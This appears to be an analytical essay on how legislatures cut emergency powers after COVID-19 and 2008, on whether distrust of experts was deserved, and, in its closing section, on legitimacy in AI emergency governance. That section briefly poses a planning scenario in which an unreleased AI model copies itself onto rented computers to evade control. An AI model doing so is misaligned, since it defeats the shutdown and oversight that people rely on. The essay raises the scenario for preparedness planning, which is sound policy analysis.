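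In May 2021, about 54% of Pennsylvania voters approved each amendment limiting the governor's emergency powers (Hughes, 2021, *Voters back curtailing Wolf’s emergency powers in win for GOP lawmakers*). The law firm Littler says Pennsylvania was the first state to limit its governor's emergency powers in this way during the pandemic. In June, the legislature used its new power to end the coronavirus disaster declaration but kept some regulatory waivers in place (Hughes, 2021, *Legislature votes to immediately end Pa.’s coronavirus disaster declaration*).

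The amendments may not prevent the action by Wolf that most angered Republican legislators, closing businesses. His administration argued that the health secretary could close them without a disaster declaration. If so, a future health secretary could still do that. But a governor dealing with a long flood recovery would need the legislature's approval to extend a disaster declaration beyond three weeks. Such declarations let officials waive regulations, buy supplies quickly and move money to relief.

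Ohio's Senate Bill 22, in force since June 2021, also limits the powers of local health boards. The table draws on Hughes's reporting and on *S.B. 22 Final Analysis* (Bethel and Hoskins, 2021), the Ohio legislature's official summary.

| Who | In 2020 | Under the 2021 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's governor | Could declare a disaster for 90 days and renew it. Legislators needed a two-thirds vote to end it without the governor's consent. | Can declare one for 21 days. Only legislators can extend it, and a simple majority can end it at any time. |
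| Ohio's governor | Had no general 90-day limit on a state of emergency. | Needs the legislature's approval after 90 days. Legislators can end the emergency after 30. |
| Ohio's health department | Could issue disease-control orders that legislators had no power to cancel by resolution. | Can still issue them, but legislators can cancel them by resolution at any time. |
| Ohio's local health boards | Could close schools generally and ban public gatherings in an epidemic. | Can close a specific school with a confirmed case, and can give orders only to specific people and businesses linked to the disease. |

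Suppose a dangerous infection appears in one of ten schools in an Ohio town. In 2020 the local health board could have closed all ten and cancelled the county fair. Now it can close the affected school if the disease is unusually prevalent, and quarantine people who had direct contact with a diagnosed pupil. It can't close a second school until a case is confirmed there. The state health department could order wider closures, but legislators could cancel them. The state must also pay the legal costs of anyone who successfully challenges an emergency order in court.

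### Limits on emergency finance after 2008

Congress had cut the powers of financial officials a decade earlier. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can no longer rescue a single firm as it rescued the insurer AIG. It can make emergency loans only through programs that have broad eligibility and the Treasury secretary's prior approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fed's 2015 rule requires at least five eligible borrowers. The rule also forbids lending to a healthy firm to save a failing one, as the Fed did when it helped JP Morgan Chase take over Bear Stearns.

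Congress also took an emergency power away from the Treasury. When investors rushed to withdraw an estimated $250 billion from money market funds in September 2008, the Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion in such funds without asking Congress. It used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to protect the value of the dollar. No money market fund called on the guarantee, and the Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees. A few weeks later, in the act that created the bank rescue program, Congress banned the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for such guarantees again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020). Dodd-Frank later restricted a different kind of guarantee. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had guaranteed bank debt in 2008, and it now needs Congress's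 approval to do so in a crisis.

Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, the top lawyers at the Fed, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, argued in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018) that Congress had removed or weakened essential tools, and that it is usually too late to add tools once a crisis has begun. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair in 2008, was less worried about losing the power to rescue single firms, because Dodd-Frank also gave regulators a new way to wind up large failing firms. Brookings likewise judges that the act improved regulators' options overall.

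In March 2020, as markets seized up, the Fed opened six emergency programs, each with the Treasury secretary's approval. The Treasury still could not guarantee money market funds, so the Fed lent financial institutions money to buy the funds' assets, and the Treasury pledged $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover any losses.

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March, temporarily removed several of the limits. It gave the Treasury up to $500 billion, most of it to support Fed programs, and lifted the ban on money market guarantees. It also approved FDIC guarantees in advance until the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CARES Act (P.L. 116-136) Section 4008*.

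*The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020* (Menand, 2021) found that fifteen of the sixteen Fed programs it examined conflicted with at least one provision of existing law. Dodd-Frank allows emergency lending only for "providing liquidity to the financial system", which Menand reads as generally ruling out credit for ordinary businesses and cities. The CARES Act described such credit as serving that purpose. Menand concludes that this made nearly all the lending under the Fed's emergency powers lawful, but objects that changing the rules without saying so makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

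Labonte (2021) reports in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* that Congress tightened the rules again in December 2020, when it barred the Fed from reopening its CARES Act programs for corporate bonds, municipal debt and midsize businesses. Congress can evidently restore powers within weeks when the danger is great enough. But the ban on rescuing single firms went untested in 2020, since no financial giant was collapsing as AIG had in 2008.

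### Denmark's epidemic law

Denmark's parliament took back control without removing most of the powers. On 12 March 2020 it had unanimously passed an emergency law in one day, skipping the usual 30-day procedure. The law gave the government very broad powers for a year, including the power to close shops and restrict public transport. Lauta (2021) writes in *The Eternal Emergency?* that granting them for a full year was probably a mistake.

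In November 2020, Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen ordered farmers to cull all their mink because a mutated form of the coronavirus was spreading on the farms. Officials had reportedly told her hours earlier that the government had no legal basis for the order. The minister responsible lost his post. Around the same time, parliament and interest groups rejected the government's first draft of a permanent epidemic law, which resembled the emergency law. The government then negotiated a new version with most of the parties and removed every provision for forced vaccination, as The Local (2020) reported.

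The permanent law replaced the emergency one in March 2021. It works in stages:

1. Parliament votes on whether a disease is a critical threat to society. Only then can the government use its full range of restrictions.
2. Ministers take the most intrusive measures to parliament's Epidemics Committee, which can block them.
3. Courts automatically review measures that resemble detention.

When infections rose in November 2021, the government brought back its COVID-19 pass for restaurants and clubs with the committee's approval, according to The Nomad Today. Lauta notes that the law has no mechanism for declaring an emergency over and only partly defines the division of labor between health experts and politicians.

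Two ministries later suggested that they should be able to require masks and passes for less serious diseases without going through parliament. The Local's *Why Danish government is considering more scope for epidemic restrictions* reports that the government's allies were sceptical, and that the Danish Council on Ethics feared the same restrictions might apply to ordinary flu.

### Why legislatures acted

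Danes' trust in their government had risen by early 2021, as parliament was taking back control, so lost trust is a poor explanation for Denmark's law. A legislature may want its powers back simply because an emergency has lasted longer than it expected.

In the United States, party control is the best-supported explanation for why states cut emergency powers. A study summarized by the Lerner Center at Syracuse University found that states where Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship were more likely to limit emergency health powers. Rivalry between parties also mattered in some places. In Kansas, a conservative legislature stripped the Democratic governor and local health officers of powers to order restrictions. One former local health official, quoted in *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought the legislature "really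 wanted to punish the governor".

Rivalry between parties does not explain Ohio's Senate Bill 22. Republican governor Mike DeWine vetoed the bill, and every vote to override him came from a Republican, according to Meigs Independent Press' *Ohio legislature overrides DeWine veto of pandemic authority bill*. Limits also passed in states under Democratic control. Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021) lists New York and New Jersey among the ten states that limited their governors' authority in the first half of 2021.

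Organized campaigns helped, but how much is unclear. Two conservative groups spent at least $150,000 supporting Pennsylvania's amendments, or roughly a cent per resident. That seems too little to have decided the vote by itself, though campaigners can also influence legislators before a question reaches the ballot.

Some legislators raised a constitutional objection that does not depend on distrust of experts. Republicans in North Carolina argued that emergency powers were meant for short events such as hurricanes, according to *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response*. In Ohio, Representative Scott Wiggam complained that one person had made the most important decisions of the year. Lawyers in many countries had similar concerns, and *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* describes widespread calls for pandemic laws that would return control to legislatures.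 This objection explains time limits and renewal votes better than it explains a ban on mask mandates, because a legislature that only wanted a say could have required its own approval for mandates.

Pennsylvania's vote is the most direct evidence that the public wanted these laws, and many people saw it as a referendum on Wolf's handling of the pandemic. But the ballot question was about who should control the length of an emergency, so a voter who completely trusted the health department could still have voted yes. The 2022 midterm elections are evidence to the contrary. Voters in Wisconsin and Michigan re-elected governors whose COVID-19 measures opponents had successfully challenged in court, although some critics of public health measures won elsewhere, as *Midterm Maelstrom* reports. Voters weigh many issues in an election, so neither result is strong evidence about trust. A better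 test would be whether, among states controlled by the same party, those where trust in health officials fell most were the most likely to pass limits.

The link between lost support and lost powers is clearer for the Fed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the crisis changed how the public saw the Fed and how Congress dealt with it, arguably in large part because of the emergency lending. People particularly disliked the secrecy of the loans, and Dodd-Frank required the Fed to name its borrowers after a delay. The act also banned rescues of single firms, which had been the most controversial loans.

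### Danger and accountability

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, told NPR that the United States is now "in a much weaker position" to handle a health emergency. Elizabeth Platt of Temple University added that officials may lose time working out which powers they still have. The study that the Lerner Center summarizes also found higher COVID-19 death rates in states that limited emergency powers. This is weak evidence that the limits caused harm, because those states may also have differed in vaccination and public caution.

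James Hodge, who directs a public health law center at Arizona State University, defends some of the changes because they build accountability into the most restrictive measures. Ohio Senate President Matt Huffman made the same case for Senate Bill 22, saying in the Senate's *President Huffman Announces Passage of Legislative Oversight of Health Orders* that people must have a voice in how the state handles health emergencies. Legislative oversight is a reasonable answer to the complaint that experts and governors ruled without consent, and people may find it easier to accept an order that legislators have voted to extend.

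The danger of a limit depends largely on whether it delays the first response. If infections double every three days, waiting one day for a vote means 26% more infections, and waiting twelve days means sixteen times as many. Pennsylvania's governor can act immediately and needs the legislature's approval only after 21 days. In Ohio, the limit applies from the first day, because local boards have lost the power to ban gatherings.

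If Ohio's legislators vote to end an emergency because cases have fallen, the governor cannot declare a substantially similar one for 60 days without their approval, even if a worse variant arrives the following week.

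## Was the distrust deserved?

Legislators who took powers away from health officials, and parents who stopped believing those officials, may have been reacting to real failures. If so, officials had not earned some of the trust they lost. O'Neill (2013) writes in *How to trust intelligently* that "nobody sensible simply wants more trust". Sensible people want to trust those who are reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand, and to mistrust those who are not.

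People can have four quite different grounds for distrusting an expert:

1. The expert made a forecast that proved wrong.
2. The expert's judgement was careless, given what anyone in the job could have known at the time.
3. The expert was not candid, for instance by hiding a doubt or giving a false reason for a piece of advice.
4. The expert presented a choice between values as a scientific finding.

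A forecaster can be wrong without being careless. When a careful forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about one in five of them will not happen. Suppose careless forecasters are wrong twice as often, and a citizen thinks that a quarter of all forecasters are careless. After one wrong forecast, she should think there is a 40% chance that this forecaster is careless, and after a second, unrelated one, a 57% chance. But a mistake that careful and careless forecasters would all have made should not change her estimate. This is the best defence of the central bankers who called the inflation of 2021 "transitory".

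### Economists before 2008

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. Economists have a good excuse for missing the date. If lenders knew that a bank would fail in September, they would withdraw their money in August and the bank would fail then, so nobody can reliably forecast a panic.

Even if experts couldn't have predicted when the crisis would come, that doesn't excuse them for overlooking how fragile the banks were. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a conference of central bankers in 2005 that new kinds of finance might have made a meltdown more likely, so a careful observer could see the danger. But some economist is nearly always predicting a crash, and it is easy to pick out the right one afterwards. The charge of carelessness is strongest against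 bank supervisors, who could demand figures from the banks that outside economists never saw.

### Masks, air, schools and vaccines

In February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. Parmet (2026), in *Reflections and Revisionism*, counts statements by Adams and by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, among the clear errors of the pandemic. In the officials' defence, hospitals were running short of masks, and there was little good evidence about mask-wearing by the public. The shortage justified asking people to leave masks for health workers, but not telling them that masks don't work. Officials were at worst wrong if they sincerely thought masks useless to the public, though they were not candid to the extent that their real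 worry was supplies.

Health authorities were also slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. Parmet notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) took two years to say so. Documents reproduced by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that the British slogan was "Hands, Face, Space" in September 2020 and included "Fresh Air" by March 2021. People who breathe the same air usually also stand close together and touch the same door handles, so early outbreaks were consistent with several routes of infection. This excuses the delay in the first few months, but it is a weaker excuse for later ones, because opening a window is easy and an adviser who can't tell which of two routes matters should guard against both.

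Britain's decision to close schools was hasty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers made it on 18 March 2020 with limited evidence that closures would curb infections, according to the *Briefing* by CRAE, a children's rights group. Michael Gove, then a Cabinet minister, told the Inquiry that the government "did not pay enough attention" to the effect on children. According to a witness statement to the Inquiry (2025), however, schools stayed open for vulnerable children and the children of key workers, and early on people knew relatively little about the danger to staff.

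Closing schools for a few weeks under that much uncertainty was defensible. Long closures are harder to defend, since the lost teaching adds up while knowledge of the virus improves. Experts cannot use an epidemic model to decide whether a given drop in infections is worth a term of lost teaching, and those who implied that they could were presenting a value choice as science. But Parmet points out that many public health experts objected when American states reopened bars and restaurants before schools. In those cases, parents who blamed experts for the length of the closures were blaming the wrong people.

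In March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, director of the CDC, said the agency's data suggested that vaccinated people do not carry the virus. The CDC qualified her statement within days. Early studies showed that vaccinated people caught the virus much less often, and the Delta variant, which later infected many of them, had not yet spread widely in the United States. Even so, a candid official would have said that the vaccines probably reduced transmission, but that nobody knew by how much or for how long.

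The overstatement mattered because protecting other people was a main argument for vaccine passes and mandates. In England, ministers made vaccination compulsory for care home staff. The Inquiry's April 2026 report called that decision "political and not led by clinical advice" (Boucher, in *Covid-19 inquiry latest*), so anyone who lost trust in doctors over the mandate was again blaming the wrong people.

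### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is publishing its findings in instalments, the seventh of which is its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). The second, on decision-making, is the most important for trust in experts. The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". It says they should have imposed the first lockdown a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions short of lockdown might have made it shorter or unnecessary. The Inquiry rejects the criticism that it was wrong to lock down at all, but it found that none of the governments had a plan for ending the lockdown or looked hard enough at the harm it would do to disadvantaged people and to children.

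Some of the delay was the scientists' fault. The BBC reported that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said they had been "wrong" to think they could time restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to model a lockdown in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers were guessing what ministers would tolerate, and so gave them fewer options to consider. This too was an unstated value judgement within scientific advice, though the government had invited it by not stating its objectives.

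Ministers were more clearly at fault later in the year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and brought in only weak restrictions in the autumn despite warnings.

The Inquiry praised the advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, but criticised how SAGE recorded it. The minutes recorded the consensus without minority views, and only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, agreed that the minutes should have included this from the beginning. His deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, defended the consensus. He said that if advisers had given the prime minister several opinions, the prime minister would have asked which one to listen to, and so would have relied on one person's view. Vallance's note from June 2020 that Boris Johnson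 found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" lends this some support. The Inquiry concluded that the consensus approach worked on balance, but that future minutes should state how confident the group is and explain the reasons for any uncertainty.

Some of the anger at modellers was over forecasts they never made. In autumn 2020 they drew up worst-case scenarios, which describe what could realistically happen if nobody did anything to prevent it. Ministers used these to help justify a second lockdown to the public. When the worst case did not happen, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction.

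The phrase "following the science" hid who was responsible, and so did the government's selective openness. It published SAGE's minutes but was not open about the economic and social advice it received, according to the Inquiry text that East Devon Watch reprints. Some false reassurance also came directly from ministers. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that Health Secretary Matt Hancock's claim about a "protective ring" around care homes was unfounded.

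The Inquiry then made one of the mistakes it had criticised. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In its letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the certainty of that wording and found that the summary described the wrong scenario. The modelled scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 figure estimates the effect of both changes, not of the lockdown alone.

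Connah (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that the Inquiry's finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood. The regulator had not disputed that finding. The main report used the more careful word "estimated", but it is 800 pages long, and most people who read anything from the Inquiry will have read a summary. The episode fits O'Neill's warning, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that many systems built to help people judge whether institutions are trustworthy have the opposite effect.

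### Macedo and Lee against the critics

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, accuses experts of being too sure of themselves and of silencing people who doubted them. They make their case in Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025). In 2019, a WHO report reviewed the measures a government might use against a respiratory pandemic. It stressed how weak the evidence was for each, and advised against some, including border closures and the quarantine of people exposed to the virus, in all circumstances. Within months, governments around the world were using those measures and saying they were following the science, and Lee questions what science that was.

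Macedo and Lee compared the 50 American states and found no clear sign that stricter measures had reduced deaths, though they accept some evidence of an effect on infections. They also argue that nobody weighed the costs fairly. Newspapers asked epidemiologists whether they would attend a sporting event or a religious service, treating the answers as a guide for everyone. Lee objects that epidemiologists study infection for a living and could mostly work from home, so their values and hardships were not typical.

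The charge of silencing dissent centres on the Great Barrington Declaration of autumn 2020. Its signatories wanted to lift restrictions, let the virus spread among people at low risk and concentrate on protecting the vulnerable. Peterson (2025), a sympathetic reviewer, writes that Fauci and Francis Collins, head of the National Institutes of Health, persuaded news outlets and social media platforms to ignore its authors.

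Parmet is a professor of public health law who helped write an open letter that the book criticises, so she has a stake in the dispute. She still calls the two officials' efforts to quell the debate troubling. Her objections are mostly about who had power and what the data can show. Governors set the rules, more than half of them were Republicans, and by the summer of 2020 most were closer to the declaration's position than to its opponents'. The declaration never explained how to shield the vulnerable in a country where an estimated 176 million people had a condition that put them at high risk. Sweden tried and failed to shield its older people in the spring of 2020.

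Parmet objects to the comparison of deaths between states because the virus crosses state lines and the comparison does not seem to allow for how far people obeyed the rules. She cites a 2024 study by Christopher Ruhm that linked state restrictions to fewer deaths. Science-Based Medicine, a more hostile reviewer, accuses Macedo and Lee of telling interviewers that no such studies exist. Lee was more careful with Undark, saying that they can't show a systematic benefit but also can't conclude that the measures had no effect. A comparison of 50 states could easily miss a real but modest effect, because in the simplest version a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

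The Inquiry faults delay, while Macedo and Lee fault the suppression of doubt. Their views on lockdowns are hard to reconcile, because the Inquiry says lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives. Someone who lost trust because the lockdown came too late and someone who lost it because there was a lockdown at all can't both have been right about the policy, but they could both have been right about the lack of candour. The minutes that left out minority views would have misled either of them about how much the scientists agreed. The Inquiry has better evidence of this than the book does, because the scientists conceded it.

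### Whether trust followed performance

If distrust was mostly deserved, trust should have fallen furthest in the countries that did worst. Some evidence fits this pattern. Denmark had far fewer deaths than Sweden in the first year, and its government gained trust while Sweden's lost it. In earlier epidemics, young people lost more trust under weak governments. But Sweden lost less trust than the average EU country. And in New Zealand, which had very few deaths in 2020, opposition voters became more satisfied with the government only briefly.

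Causation may also run the other way. Countries with more trusting populations had fewer infections, so a distrustful public could be one reason for a government's poor results. A fair test would need more than two or three Nordic comparisons. It would compare changes in trust since 2019 with excess deaths and months of school closure, among countries that began with similar levels of trust.

Partisanship explains the American pattern better than performance does. The CDC gave everyone the same advice, yet by spring 2025 many Republicans had stopped trusting it, while nearly all Democrats still did. The agency's record alone can't explain that gap, and Parmet blames conservative politicians and media for much of it. Democrats' trust later collapsed under new leadership, which also suggests that partisanship shaped trust. Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, became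 the CDC's acting director in February 2026.

Distrust that divides along party lines can still be warranted. In Tocqueville 21's *ABC Interview*, Lee describes the policies as "profoundly and pervasively shaped by partisanship". If officials made value choices that most Democrats shared, such as treating church services as no more essential than concerts, a churchgoing Republican had a reason to distrust them that a secular Democrat lacked. Existing polls can't distinguish people who had this reason from people who stopped trusting the CDC because a television host told them to.

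### Whose side scientists seem to be on

A British survey published in September 2026 supports the idea that values matter more than competence. YouGov questioned 4,262 adults that May for the Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. Trust depended less on how people judged scientists' expertise than on whether they felt scientists were "on the side of people like them", according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026).

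Trust in scientists was high overall. On a scale of 0 to 10, 63% of people rated their trust at 7 or more, and only 5% at 3 or less. But only 42% had high trust in scientists who work for government, and 34% in those who work for private companies. Among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, 50% thought scientists were "in cahoots" with politicians and business, compared with 27% of the public. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) adds that the political divide in trust is wider for climate researchers than for researchers in any other field.

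The main finding is less surprising than it sounds, because trusting someone partly means expecting them to act in your interest. Asking whose side scientists are on is therefore close to asking about trust again. The survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot show which belief came first. Someone who stopped trusting scientists because of a lockdown might decide afterwards that scientists had never been on their side.

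The answers about honesty are more informative. Forty-six per cent agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders dislike, and only 16% disagreed. Opinion was more evenly split on whether scientists ignore evidence that contradicts their work, with 28% agreeing and 33% disagreeing. O'Neill would want to know whether these doubts about candour are accurate before anyone tried to dispel them.

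When respondents to the survey were asked what would make them more trusting, 45% chose scientists correcting misinformation, 31% chose explaining uncertainties and 20% chose debating with people who disagree. The pandemic showed that the most popular choice carries a risk, because an official may treat a dissenting colleague as a source of misinformation and try to correct him when she should debate him.

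### What candour costs

Officials often keep quiet about doubts because they fear that people will stop following the advice. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this with experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, using methods they had registered in advance. In the experiments, described in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, openness about a COVID-19 vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The officials' fear therefore has some basis, at least when the facts are unfavorable.

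Admitting uncertainty seems to damage trust less. Stedtnitz et al. ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. In the first stage, some participants saw a range around the figures for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The range did not make them believe the figures less or want the vaccine less. In the second stage, participants learned that the results had turned out worse than expected, though still within the range. Confidence in the vaccine held up somewhat better among those who had seen the range beforehand. On this evidence, SAGE could have published its confidence levels and Walensky could have said "probably" without losing much trust. However, the vaccine was imaginary, and participants learned of the disappointing results in a survey, not after months of public argument.

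Candour about drawbacks is harder to justify by its effect on compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that openness about side effects lowers uptake of a vaccine by 3 percentage points and raises trust in the health agency by 5. The average correlation between trust in health authorities and COVID-19 vaccination is 0.18. If that correlation were entirely causal, and about as many people trusted the agency as took the vaccine, a 5-point rise in trust would raise uptake in the next campaign by about 0.9 points. The agency would need three or four more campaigns to make up for the uptake it lost in the first. It would need even more if the true effect of trust is smaller, as studies that follow the same people over time suggest.

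An official who wants to give as many injections as possible this month has a motive to say little about side effects. People who suspect officials of having that motive are not being unreasonable.

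## Would expert-run AI emergency governance use up legitimacy needed later?

Several groups are planning how governments should handle an AI emergency, and most of their plans rely heavily on experts. An official who halts a dangerous AI system would have the same reasons as a health official for saying little, plus the risk that a full account of the danger could teach other people how to cause it.

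### Plans for an AI emergency

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March, argue that rivalry between the United States and China has made binding global rules on AI close to impossible, and that only a crisis may change this. They want governments to prepare by giving AI security institutes, the public bodies that test powerful AI systems for dangers, formal duties in a crisis as well as their present advisory ones. Governments would also set up emergency powers that work as follows:

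1. The government decides in advance which events will trigger the powers.
2. If one of those events happens, the powers take effect automatically.
3. Officials can quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict how AI systems operate.
4. Courts limit the powers, and strict transparency rules allow outsiders to scrutinize their use.

The paper treats the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success and the response to COVID-19 as a warning. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already existed, understood how a panic spreads and could act without waiting for everyone with a veto to agree. In 2020, the World Health Organization had no enforcement power, and people argued over where the virus came from and whether to believe the experts. But Wilkinson and colleagues judge a response mainly by whether lasting international rules followed it. By that measure the 2008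 response went well, even though Europeans then lost much of their trust in the European Central Bank and their own parliaments. A response can therefore strengthen institutions even as the public loses trust in them.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict which AI crisis will come, so they want governments to work out what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, a government should already know who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a shutdown.

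The paper's pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so it presents the results as tentative. Getting institutions to work together was useful in more scenarios than almost anything else, but decisive in only 4% of them. Containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share. If that holds up, the most effective emergency power would also be one that ordinary customers notice. The paper lists five rules a government could use to choose among capabilities. None of them explicitly includes lost public support as a drawback, although a government could count it as a side effect.

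Mengesha and colleagues also point out a weakness in preset triggers. People may disagree about whether an event has met one, and AI companies currently publish different thresholds that outsiders cannot reliably check.

The third proposal comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run it, called for AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to preserve "humanity’s control over its own future". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty.

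Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They also write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Society would find it hard to decide this using perplexity, because most voters could not tell whether a perplexity limit was strict or lax.

### Who would have to comply

During the lockdowns, governments needed millions of people to stay away from their friends day after day. A government trying to halt a dangerous AI model would at first need only a few companies to obey. It would probably need cooperation from more people later, although nobody knows exactly what the AI transition will require.

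| Stage | Who has to act | Possible request | How lost public support could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergencies | A few AI developers and owners of chips and data centers | Stop training a model or shut it down | Legislators remove the power to give such orders |
| Widespread use | Employers, workers, hospitals | Adopt AI more slowly or go without it for a time | Users turn to unregulated models, and voters reject limits |
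| Large economic change | Taxpayers and voters | Share the gains through taxes and benefits | Voters reject the plan, or taxpayers evade it |
| International control | Other governments | Admit inspectors | They refuse, or admit them and hide things |

The first stage is more like the bank rescues of 2008 than the lockdowns, because it doesn't depend on individual people choosing to comply. When a developer switches off a model, every hospital that used it has to stop, whether or not the doctors trust the government, so the finding that a person's trust has only a tiny effect on their compliance is not very relevant. The public matters at this stage mainly because it elects the legislators, who can cut emergency powers once the danger seems to have passed.

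Even a small number of companies can be hard to supervise because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities cannot see into. A developer could secretly continue a banned training run, and its own staff would be the people most likely to expose it. Many might be willing, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown (Landemore and Tang, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). But an engineer who believed that a rival company had written the order would have less reason to report a breach. Voluntary compliance therefore matters even at this stage, though only among a few thousand specialists.

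The number of people who would have to comply with a halt would also grow quickly if developers released powerful models for anyone to download. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle note in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026) that startups, individual researchers and even hobbyists could then run them. A halt would begin to resemble a lockdown, with many people deciding in private whether to obey.

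Foreign governments are a separate problem because another country's emergency laws do not bind them. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, reported by AI News (2026), a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries with the most advanced AI.

Landemore compares the AI race between countries to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag but will settle for the hare if he expects the others to leave. Countries might likewise all prefer a slower and safer race but keep going because they fear that the others will. They need a witness they all believe to confirm that the others are slowing down too. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent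 evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators whom the companies engage, using risk thresholds the companies chose, cannot reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world as the witness. Its members would depend on technical evidence, so inspectors would still need real access.

Closed expert rule could therefore do more damage abroad than at home. A government can force a domestic company to obey an unexplained order, but it cannot force another government to believe that the order was justified or that the company complied.

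### How much trust there is to lose

RAND, an American research organization, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Sargent and colleagues report that 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. When RAND then asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above".

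Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted none of the options. Those who did choose mostly preferred partnerships, either between countries or between government and companies. Each extra point someone gave to the importance of oversight was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and 9% lower odds of choosing private companies. But the question was about who should run advanced AI, and someone could want a company to run it and a government to regulate it.

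In the United States, most Democrats, independents and Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). An AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found similar demand for action. Far fewer Americans are confident that the government would regulate AI well, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI.

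| American adults who | Share |
|---|---|
| Say it is very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 80% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% |
| Trust the government to regulate AI responsibly (Stanford HAI) | 31% |
| Have at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 25% |
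| Have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence (Pew Research Center) | 5% |

The United States is an extreme case, with the lowest trust of any country in the AI Index, at 31%. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. An emergency agency in Singapore would start with much more trust, so it could also lose more.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries they surveyed, including China and the United States. People's trust in their government did not affect how much they supported regulation. The researchers also asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans with randomly varied features. Plans that put safety first had a 12-percentage-point advantage over plans that put innovation first. Government control had an advantage of about 3 points over control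 by technology firms, as did international rules over national ones. But Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most.

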